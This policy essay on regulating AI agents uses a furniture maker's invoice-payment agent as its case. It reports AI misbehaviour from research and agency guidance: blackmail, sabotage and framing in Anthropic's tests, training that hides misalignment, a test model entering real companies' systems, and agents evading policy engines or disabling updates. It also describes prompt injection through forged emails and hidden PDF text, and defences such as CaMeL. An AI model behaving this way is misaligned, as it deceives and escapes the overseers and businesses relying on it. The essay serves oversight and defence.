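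The three state laws address very large harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Those kinds include theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, but reaching the damage threshold would take roughly 200,000 payments the size of the timber merchant's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None is a consumer-protection or payments law, and a developer could obey all three while its model remained easy to fool with an invoice.

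### Do the rules cover a model that is still in testing?

Models can cause harm before anyone sells them. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a Google cybersecurity test, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed similar incidents. At that stage, a model has no customers whose payment caps could limit it, and the only workflow around it is the developer's test environment.

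Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to order a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Soares reports that the Commission has sent its first formal requests for information about how providers protect their models, give outside testers access and monitor models after release.

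It is unsettled whether these powers extend to unreleased models. The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the large pre-training run. The Act gives this reading some support, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, which can happen well before release.

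Article 2(8), however, exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory. A model that guesses a stranger's password during a laboratory test was not meant to act outside the laboratory. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built on concepts such as "placing on the market", and that applying the Office's powers to unreleased models raises complex questions.

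Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and expertise. But when he listed those powers for Soares, he spoke of recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market". During testing, the Commission probably has a better case for demanding information and risk assessments than for ordering a recall, because a model that isn't yet on the market can't be recalled.

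Even a valid order might achieve little, because a provider can say it has shut down the offending model and moved on to another, as Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares. He would rather regulators check whether companies keep their promises under the Code and specify what companies must do after an incident, which might include cutting off a model's internet access until they have solved the problem.

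California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from its own internal use of frontier models. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments to the state.

### Does computing power identify the right models?

Computing power, or compute, is an attractive trigger for regulation as long as the most capable models are also the ones that take the most compute to train. A developer can plan and count the operations in a training run, so a regulator can know before the run starts whether the law will apply, without anyone having to agree on how capable the model is.

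Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, casts doubt on this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. He explained that algorithms have improved so fast that compute has become a poor guide to capability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

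The figure would mean less if it left out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes this stage. California's definition of a frontier model also counts later training, and under that definition most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models.

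Anthropic itself probably remains covered. A company becomes a frontier developer by training even one model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter replying to backslashN, makes an informed guess that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more. But SB 53's main duties concern a developer's frontier models, so Anthropic could be subject to the law while the cheaper model that pays the furniture maker's invoices is not.

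The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers most of these models, but it may not for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about fifteen months.

Lowering the thresholds would create a different problem, because the rules would then cover smaller developers. A federal bill circulating in Washington would set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that this is about 100 times below the level of leading models. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argues that it would burden smaller developers and so favour the richest laboratories. Kaplan's disclosure weakens the comparison, since several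 leading models evidently needed far less than 10²⁷ operations. The concern about small companies still applies, and it becomes more serious as training gets more efficient and more start-ups can afford a capable model. Sacks attributes the bill to Anthropic, which would give both sides of this argument a stake in where the threshold is set.

Legislators could instead measure the results of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories pace their work partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Figures from Kaplan's reply, reported by Radar Digital, show that models with similar losses can differ in capability. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better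 loss than its o3 model but a lower score, 137 against 149. The comparison is rough because the companies measured loss on different data, but reinforcement learning adds abilities that pretraining loss does not measure. Kaplan also warns that capping pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

He prefers to combine tests of what a finished model can do, whether it can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. He and Pachocki are discussing voluntary limits on development, but the same trade-off applies to a statute. A trigger based on capability tracks what legislators care about, but it takes effect only after the developer has trained the model, and it depends on tests that the model may recognise as tests.

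The EU's arrangement is a reasonable compromise. Officials can easily apply a presumption based on compute, and the Commission can designate an efficient model that falls below the threshold. California has no such power, but from January 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

### Rules triggered by the size of the firm

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose a law that would cover developers based on a feature of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research and development, instead of a feature of its models. The law could then regulate how the whole company manages risk. They argue that this approach spares small firms and avoids tying the law to a technical threshold that soon goes out of date. It would also suit risks that are not specific to one model,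 such as poor security or careless internal use. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which such a law would cover.

Sacks is close to this position. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his view that some of the federal bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies".

California's $500 million revenue test is already a trigger of this type, but it applies only alongside the compute test. A developer with $50 billion in revenue and no model above 10²⁶ operations would fall outside the law. Removing the compute test would close that gap, but the law would then also cover large companies that build nothing dangerous, unless it defined the relevant business another way.

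Firm-based triggers can also miss powerful models. A laboratory funded by investors can train a very powerful model before it sells anything, sometimes years before it has much revenue. Research spending is a better sign, but companies can spread it across subsidiaries and partners, so the law would need to count affiliates together, as SB 53 does for revenue. Cheaper training also undermines any test of size, because if a small company can build what only a giant could build two years earlier, its finances and electricity use will not make it stand out.

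This matters less for business agents than for the gravest risks. A single obscure developer could do great harm with a model that helps people make weapons. But few furniture makers will buy an accounts agent built on a model they have never heard of, so for ordinary business use, a trigger based on the firm would cover most of the market as long as it stays this concentrated. Ziosi and her co-authors still list which companies to cover among the design choices California has to make.

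### How well does good training carry over?

Once a law covers the right developers, its effect depends on what they can change. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence in *Teaching Claude Why*. They investigated why Claude had blackmailed people in Anthropic's fictional tests and traced most of the problem to a gap in training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, which had been enough for a chatbot. But when the model was given tools and a goal in an office setting, it apparently fell back on patterns from the text it was first trained on, which included a good deal of science fiction about AI.

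The researchers then compared several remedies, mostly on the older model Claude Sonnet 4, using tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

- They trained the model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations very similar to the tests. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.
- When the examples also contained good reasons for behaving well, it fell to about 3%. A larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%.
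- They achieved the same result with a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. These used no tools and put the model itself under no temptation.
- In a separate experiment, documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Training on the advice conversations produced the most encouraging result for a regulator, because the conversations were so unlike the tests. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Evidently, a developer can instil some habits that hold up in unfamiliar settings.

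If a statute required a blackmail rate below 1% on a published test, a developer could comply most easily by training on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a rate near zero after training on scenarios like those in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it hides misalignment without removing much of it. Regulators would need to use tests that developers had not seen and to examine the training as well as the score.

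A model's training history matters because the stages of training interact. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on text about their intended principles before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the text used in the earlier stage. An auditor who examined only the last stage could not predict the difference.

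Seven months after Kutasov's results, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, gave a gloomier assessment of alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team has moved towards more immediately useful work, including detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carried over unusually well in tests on older models with made-up dilemmas, while Lindsey describes what usually happens. A law can reasonably require developers to use the better methods and show their results, but it would be unwise to assume that a model that passes the tests will behave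 well in every workplace.

In a fictional test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Companies that sell agents often give them their own brand names. The result comes from one test of one older model, but it suggests that a system provider could weaken a developer's safety training by renaming the model.

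### What the developer cannot know

Some information, such as the furniture maker's invoices, does not exist when the developer trains the model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once a model operates with particular tools in a particular setting, so risk management has to continue after deployment.

The developer may have tested the model with a payment tool, but not with the one the system provider later wrote, which might treat a blank currency field as euros. The developer does not know that the agent can edit supplier records, that a manager has raised the limit for unapproved payments, or that two timber merchants in the order book have almost the same name. It also cannot tell whether a mistake will inconvenience a multinational or leave a sole trader unable to pay the rent.

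Testing with tools attached, as the Code requires, narrows this gap, but a developer can test only a sample of the setups its customers will build. The AI Act requires the developer to tell system providers about the model's capabilities and limits, while the furniture maker has no general duty to tell the developer what it has connected to the model. A developer that hosts its own model may see some of the resulting traffic, but it still would not know which of the bank accounts in that traffic was the right one.

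Even a better model might not be able to tell a fraudulent request from a real one. Suppose two emails arrive with the same wording and the same new account number. One comes from the timber merchant, which really has changed banks, and the other from a thief who has taken over its mailbox. The correct action differs, but the model can't tell from the text which email is real. A developer can train the model to ask for confirmation before it changes any account, but somebody at the furniture maker still has to answer, and has to ring the merchant on the old telephone number instead of the one in the email.

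## What can rules on the workflow require?

A rule on the workflow could make that phone call compulsory. The furniture maker could comply by telling the agent in its standing instructions never to pay a new account until somebody has confirmed the change, or by setting up the payment software to reject any transfer to an account with no recorded confirmation. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) explain in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that an instruction makes a bad payment less likely but doesn't prevent it if the model attempts the payment anyway. The payment software would reject an unconfirmed transfer whatever the model had read.

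Most controls that work outside the model are older than AI agents, and companies have long used them on employees and ordinary programs. Each control catches some failures and misses others.

### What the agent can reach

Under least privilege, the furniture maker decides which tools the agent gets before it starts. Safin and Balta add that a company can also restrict what a tool accepts, which they call tool fencing. The payment tool could accept only a supplier number and an amount, and look up the account in the supplier records itself. A thief's account number in a forged email would then be useless unless the agent could also edit those records. Because the tool enforces this limit, it holds even when the model produces a call that exceeds it.

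Least privilege fails when permissions exceed what the task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of an email assistant that can write to any inbox. It also fails when the task requires a dangerous permission. If the agent's work includes updating bank details, a thief who cannot edit the records can try to get the agent to edit them. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem, and it occurs in the agencies' example of the procurement agent, whose output other agents had also come to trust.

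To show the bank's system that it is allowed to act, an agent presents a key or token, a string of characters that grants access. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that companies often give agents long-lived keys because this is the fastest way to get them running. The keys then sit unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds them can use them. A short-lived key or token expires when the job ends, so a stolen copy is useless after that. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting such tokens. But expiry does not stop the forged invoice attack, because the agent still holds a valid key or token when it follows the thief's instructions.

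A company can also check the agent's permissions at every tool call instead of only at the start. If the furniture maker suspended a supplier at ten o'clock, an agent that had checked its permissions at nine and stored the result would keep paying that supplier. The agencies describe a customer-support agent that relied on stored permissions after an attacker had taken over its scheduling component. The attacker used it to reach account-management functions, then moved on to the agents that handled billing and refunds.

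Checking every call makes the company depend on the checking service. If the service breaks down, all payments either stop or go through unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping payments the only acceptable default where regulation requires the check, so a software fault could leave 400 suppliers waiting for their money.

Isolation puts the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it can reach only approved systems. This limits how far an attack can spread. NIST warns about the convenient alternative, running an agent on an employee's computer under her account, where it can do whatever she can and its actions look like hers. But even a well-isolated invoice agent has to read outside email and send instructions to the bank, and a thief needs only those two connections to steal money.

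### Limits on amounts and roles

Spending limits are the easiest control to write into a rule. The €5,000 limit applies to each payment separately, so it misses a thief who requests many small ones. A daily ceiling would limit the total, much as brokers cap automated trading. If small payments normally come to €150,000 a day and the furniture maker sets the ceiling at €200,000, a thief could still take eleven payments of €4,400 on a normal day without reaching it. A lower ceiling would catch the thief sooner but would also hold up honest payments at the end of a busy month. Limits on speed have the same weakness, because they interrupt an agent that suddenly makes hundreds of calls but not one that makes a single bad call every morning.

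Separation of duties means that nobody can both change a supplier's account and pay into it. The agencies suggest giving agents narrow roles, such as reading or acting, and requiring several agents to agree on actions of moderate importance. Separating duties works among people because a thief has to fool two of them, but the same fraudulent email may well deceive two agents that run on the same model. Splitting the work helps most when the second agent never receives the email and checks the request against other information, such as the account the supplier has used for years.

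### Undoing mistakes and stopping the agent

Some controls limit the damage after the agent has made a mistake. Safin and Balta recommend write staging, in which the agent's change to an important record remains a draft until someone commits it. The furniture maker could hold every payment to a recently changed account for two days. The delay helps only if somebody notices the problem in that time, and it also delays payment to honest suppliers that have changed banks.

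People can also easily misjudge which actions are reversible. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector agent that classifies documents and emails them to the responsible office. They class the emails as reversible, partly because recipients can correct errors. That is reasonable for a misdirected form, but an agent could use the same sort of tool to email a supplier's bank details to a thief, and nobody could undo that disclosure.

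A stop function lets an operator halt the agent, but it works only if somebody notices trouble. The invoice agent handles 50 invoices an hour, so it may have processed 50 by the time a clerk returns from an hour's lunch and sees a strange log. Closing the program may not be enough, because payments may already be waiting at the bank and the agent may have started other agents. A useful stop function would also cancel the agent's credentials and freeze the queue. The agencies recommend that companies be able to return an agent to an earlier version known to behave well, but this would not recover money already paid out.

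### When each step is allowed but the sequence is not

The invoice agent is allowed to read suppliers' bank details so that it can make payments, and to email people outside the company so that it can answer suppliers' questions. If it reads the timber merchant's bank details and then emails them to a stranger, a permission system that checks each call separately would approve both calls, because the agent has permission for each.

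Removing either permission would prevent the leak but also stop the agent from doing its job. A filter that scans outgoing emails for account numbers would catch some leaks, but it would also flag a legitimate email asking a supplier to confirm its own details. The stranger's email is a violation because of where the information came from and where it is going.

Kaptein and colleagues therefore argue that a company should govern the path, meaning the sequence of steps an agent has taken on a task. Before each action, software called a policy engine compares the proposed action with the path so far. Each of the company's policies is a function

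π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

which gives the probability that the proposed action would violate that policy. Its inputs are as follows.

- A is the agent, with its registered purpose, owner and risk class.
- P is the path so far, including what each step took in and returned.
- s\* is the action the agent proposes to take next.
- Σ is a record shared by all the company's agents, for example of which ones have read restricted data.

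Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only A and the type of action in s\*. A policy must also be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same score. An auditor can then reproduce any decision from the stored inputs.

The engine combines the scores of all its policies into one, v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, which is the probability of at least one violation if violations of different policies are independent. It then allows the action, blocks it, or pauses the task, perhaps to ask a person.

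The bank-details case needs only two of the paper's example policies. One scores any action that sends data outside the company according to the most sensitive data the agent has read. The other gives a score that rises steadily with the number of steps, to catch agents that wander. Suppose the furniture maker rates bank details 3 out of 5 for sensitivity and orders 1 out of 5, and sets the maximum path length at 30 steps.

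| | After reading bank details | After reading the order book |
|---|---|---|
| Path so far | Open email, open attachment, read bank details | Open email, open attachment, read order |
| Proposed action | Email an outside address | Email an outside address |
| Sensitivity policy | 3/5 = 0.6 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Path-length policy | 3/30 = 0.1 | 3/30 = 0.1 |
| Combined score | 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64 | 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28 |

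If the company pauses anything above 0.3, the engine sends the second email and holds the first for the clerk, although the agent proposed the same action both times. The company needs to choose this threshold carefully. Ten policies that each return only 0.05 combine to 0.40, so a company that keeps adding policies can end up stopping most of its agent's useful work.

### How small risks add up

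The engine scores one action at a time, but the furniture maker also needs to know how many violations to expect in total. Kaptein and colleagues give the company a risk budget, B. The company tries to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected number of tasks that end in a violation at or below B. If its only aim were to limit violations, the best policy would be to block everything.

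A risk that looks negligible for one step can use up the budget quickly. Suppose each step independently has a 0.1% chance of a violation. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. At six steps per invoice, the agent takes 50 steps in roughly eight invoices. In a full day it takes 2,400 steps, so the chance of at least one violation rises to 91%, and the expected number of violations is 2.4.

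A regulator who approved the agent because 99.9% of its actions were acceptable would be allowing about 50 violations a month. To average no more than one a month, the furniture maker would need a violation rate of about 0.002% per step, roughly fifty times lower.

Assuming that errors are independent can also be misleading. If the model misreads one supplier's new invoice template, it will probably misread every invoice that uses it. The average error rate stays the same, but the errors come in clusters, so a company that tests its agent during a week with few errors will think the agent is safer than it is.

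The paper's budget can largely miss a leak in the middle of a task because it counts only the score at the final step. The paper's reason is that each score already reflects the earlier path, but under the sensitivity policy, an action that sends nothing outside the company scores zero. If the engine allows the email with the bank details and the agent then files the invoice, the task ends with a low score and the leak hardly counts against the budget. A company could fix this by carrying the highest score forward to the end of the task.

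A bigger difficulty is that nobody yet knows whether a score of 0.64 means a 64% chance of a violation. Kaptein and colleagues present a conceptual framework without experiments. All three are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing such an engine, and they write that its scores currently indicate how serious a concern is, not how probable. Turning the scores into probabilities would take many recorded paths labelled by people as violations or non-violations. Until somebody collects them, a company can use a risk budget to set priorities, but a regulator could not check it.

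The engine also has to detect every action. An agent that can write and run code may send an email from inside a script, and the engine would record only a single "run script" step. The paper also assumes that agents do not plan ways around the engine, which it describes as reasonable for the agents of March 2026 but fragile. NIST warns that an agent looking for a way to reach its goal may exploit weaknesses or use forgotten credentials to gain more access. The simplest remedy for an invoice agent is not to let it run code.

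### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

Developers have made models harder to trick with hidden instructions, but how often attacks succeed still depends heavily on what the agent is doing. Anthropic reported in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that no attack succeeded in a coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in about 79% of cases without the safeguards and 57% with them. Newer models may well do better. But a thief can send 200 emails to an accounts department for almost no money, so relying on the model to detect every attack is a poor way to protect a bank account.

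Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) accept in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* that the model will sometimes be fooled, and try to make this harmless. Their system, CaMeL, separates planning from reading. Applied to the furniture maker, it would work like this:

1. A planning model sees only the company's own request, such as "pay this invoice if it matches an order". It writes a short program of tool calls and never sees the email.
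2. A second model reads the email and the PDF and extracts the values that the program needs, such as the amount. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with its source and with who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks those labels against the company's policies. One policy might require that the account number in any payment come from the supplier records.

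White text in the PDF reaches only the reading model, which cannot add steps to the program. If the reading model returns the thief's account number, the label shows that the number came from an email, and the software blocks the payment. The same labels would stop the agent from sending the timber merchant's bank details to a stranger. The protection works even if neither model detects a problem.

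CaMeL gives up some usefulness in return. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in settings such as banking and office email, it completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It has particular trouble with tasks whose steps can't be planned until the agent has read something. The planning model can include a search of the delivery notes in case an invoice and an order differ, but it is unlikely to plan for an email saying that this invoice replaces two earlier ones and that a credit note is on the supplier's website. An ordinary agent could follow that up, while CaMeL would probably have to hand the invoice to the clerk. The furniture maker bought an agent instead of a script largely to deal with cases like this.

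The design also protects actions better than it protects facts. If hidden text makes the reading model report 54 boards instead of 44, the program will use the wrong number, correctly labelled as coming from the invoice. CaMeL won't catch the error because no unauthorised action has taken place, though a comparison with the order book and delivery notes may catch it.

Requiring this design for every agent would make some agents much less useful. A narrower rule could require that text from outside the company never determine where money goes. That would place little burden on the furniture maker, and it could be met with CaMeL, a restricted payment tool or a method not yet invented.

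### What governments have asked for

Official bodies have published much advice on these controls, nearly all of it voluntary. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced guidance it wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies (CISA, 2026). The agencies sort the risks of AI agents into five groups.

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when someone steals its identity.
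- Design and configuration risks come from choices such as checking permissions only at start-up or adding an outside component that nobody has vetted.
- Behaviour risks include agents that meet a goal in a way nobody wanted. The agencies' example is an agent that disables security updates because restarts would reduce a system's running time.
- Structural risks come from connections, as when one agent's invented fact becomes another agent's input.
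- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a wrong payment and nobody can work out which one caused it.

The agencies recommend versions of nearly every control described so far, along with approval by a person before any high-impact action. The approval requirement is a little odd given their advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, since a company that followed that advice strictly would have few high-impact actions to approve. The agencies probably expect many companies to use agents for riskier tasks than they recommend. Until security practices and standards mature, they want companies to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. These are only recommendations, so the furniture maker can lawfully ignore them.

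Singapore's government launched a framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It asks organisations that build or buy agents to assess and limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the government updated the framework in May with case studies of companies applying it to groups of agents and to agents bought from others. These examples may help the furniture maker more than another list of principles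 would.

NIST is working on technical standards, which take longer. The agency's AI centre launched an initiative on agents in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three parts as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. In the same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre asked companies which existing standards for managing access could be adapted to agents, in a concept paper titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, with comments open until 18 December.

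The NIST project closest to a list of required controls is a set of overlays, which adapt the agency's general catalogue of security controls to particular technologies. In *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), NIST placed the volume on agents last in a series of five and planned to finish the series in 2027. In October, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the overlays for single and multiple agents as proposals. (The new title follows an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) US federal agencies must apply the general catalogue to their own systems, so the volume on agents may eventually matter a great deal to them, but a private furniture maker could choose whether to use it.

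The binding rules are more general. EU data protection law already requires the furniture maker to secure the names and bank details its agent handles, at a level appropriate to the risk, but it does not specify which controls an agent needs. The AI Act's requirements on logging, human oversight and cybersecurity will bind providers of hiring agents from December 2027, but they do not cover an agent that only pays invoices. None of these texts bans paying a changed account before somebody has confirmed it, which is the one rule that would have protected the timber merchant.

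### Prescribing a control or demanding a result

A lawmaker who wanted to add that protection could require the phone call, or could set a maximum rate of misdirected payments and let the furniture maker decide how to meet it. Data protection law takes a third approach, requiring measures "appropriate" to the risk. An inspector could verify quite different things under each approach.

| What the rule says | What an inspector could check | How the rule could fail |
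|---|---|---|
| Telephone the supplier before paying a changed account | Enter a test change and see whether payment stops; compare call records with account changes | The clerk calls the number in the forged email |
| Send no more than one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account | Count misdirected payments over a long period | Errors are rare, come to light late or go unreported |
| Take measures appropriate to the risk | Read the company's reasons and compare its controls with accepted practice | The company and the inspector disagree about what is appropriate |

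An inspector can check a prescribed control in an afternoon without having to understand how the model works. But prescribed controls are hard to update. If thieves learn to imitate a supplier's voice, a company required to phone suppliers for confirmation must keep doing so until lawmakers change the rule. Companies may also do only what the rule requires.

A rule on results leaves room for better methods, but showing compliance takes a lot of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one payment in 10,000 is misdirected, the furniture maker would need about 30,000 payments in a row without an error. At 400 a day, that takes 75 working days, during which the provider may well update the model. Even a perfect record would be little help in predicting the outcome of the next attack, because thieves change their methods when the old ones stop working. Results are more useful for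 common mistakes, such as matching an invoice to the wrong order, which a company can count every week.

Even a prescribed control needs more than one successful test. The payment software might block the inspector's test change but still let a payment through when the confirmation service is down, because an engineer added a fallback to avoid delays. In *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks*, Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli (2026) point out that filters running alongside an agent cannot detect this sort of flaw, because it lies in the workflow's structure. They built a tool that checks a workflow's design against twelve rules before it runs. They tested the tool on 48 workflows with known flaws and 168 variants with the same logic in a different layout, and report that it detected violations reliably even when the layout obscured them.

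Their examples came from social media moderation and Wikipedia, and they created the flaws themselves, so how well the tool would work in a messy accounts department remains unknown. They also found that none of ten professional agent platforms checked all three of the following before use: whether components fit together, whether agents stay within set constraints, and whether several agents coordinate properly. An inspector examining a workflow's design today would often have to do much of the work by hand.

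Design checks and path policies complement each other. An inspector could review the workflow's structure for routes around a control, then replay stored paths through the policy engine to check the decisions the company reported. Because the policies are deterministic, a different decision would mean that somebody had changed the policy or the records. This would work for the furniture maker only if its platform let outside software intercept the agent's actions. Some hosted services provide only logs, which let a company detect a violation but not prevent it.

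The best rule for bank details probably lies between a compulsory phone call and a target for errors. It could require payment software to reject any changed account until the company has confirmed it through a channel that the request didn't supply. The furniture maker could call the old number, ask the merchant in person or use a method that doesn't exist yet. An inspector could test whether the software rejects the payment, look for ways around it and ask how the company confirmed the last twenty changes.

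## What do financial rules for automated systems show?

Since 2011, a rule of this kind has required US stockbrokers to place automatic checks between their trading systems and the stock exchanges, whatever software generates the orders. Automated trading is probably the best-tested case of legally required workflow-level controls, because brokers have long used them and there is an official account of a major failure.

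### Checks in front of the exchange

Most investors reach a stock exchange through a broker, whose software splits up their orders and sends them on. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which makes these brokers gatekeepers. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued against the broker Knight Capital, explains that their controls must block orders that would take the broker or a customer past a credit or capital limit set in advance. They must also block apparent mistakes, such as duplicate orders or orders with an abnormal price or size.

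The EU's rules for algorithmic trading have applied since January 2018. They are part of its financial markets law, MiFID II, and technical standards called RTS 6 give the details.

| | US market access rule | EU rules (MiFID II and RTS 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before each order | Credit and capital thresholds; blocks on abnormal prices, abnormal sizes and duplicates | Limits on price, order value, order volume and number of messages |
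| Testing | No set procedure, but controls must be "reasonably designed" | Tests before release and before each substantial update; a designated person authorises the release |
| Stopping | Software must hold back orders that exceed a threshold | The same, plus a kill function that cancels all unexecuted orders at once |
| Review | At least once a year | Yearly self-assessment and validation |
| Named responsibility | The chief executive certifies compliance every year | Senior management approves the validation report |

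RTS 6 also requires a system to switch itself off after an algorithm has applied its strategy a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated employee turns it back on.

Neither set of rules prescribes how an algorithm should choose its trades. A broker can use a simple script or a neural network, and the same cap applies to both.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC traced the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

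A Knight program called SMARS filled customers' orders by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. An old function in SMARS, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending these once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers when copying the code. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

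When trading began, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It eventually lost over $460 million on these positions. Its trades also moved prices, including in 37 stocks where the price moved by over 10% and Knight accounted for more than half the trading.

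Knight had controls, but many were in the wrong place. Several systems screened orders before they entered SMARS, but no control compared the orders leaving it with those that had entered. A price limit did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 had. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but no software stopped trading when the account exceeded it. The main risk-monitoring screen raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so employees had to know them already.

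Before the market opened, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and employees generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw the positions growing, but they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The technology team tried to fix SMARS while it was still trading and removed the new code from the seven servers that worked. Power Peg then started on those servers too.

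Knight had also completed the reviews that the rule requires, at least on paper. Its compliance department had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, and had concluded from this that the firm complied. The reviewers did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the yearly certification after eight senior employees had signed their own. Because of a drafting error that the chief executive did not notice, the yearly certification said only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

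Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its trading loss, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the first that the SEC brought under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### Do such rules prevent failures?

Knight failed about a year after the rule took effect, so a legal duty to have controls does not ensure that a firm has them. The case is weaker evidence against the controls themselves, because Knight lacked the ones it needed. If SMARS had stopped when the account passed $2 million, the loss would have been far smaller. Knight knew how to build such a stop, since one of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies. The SEC argues that a simple second check of the servers could have averted the failure, which is plausible, though the missing check is easier to identify in hindsight.

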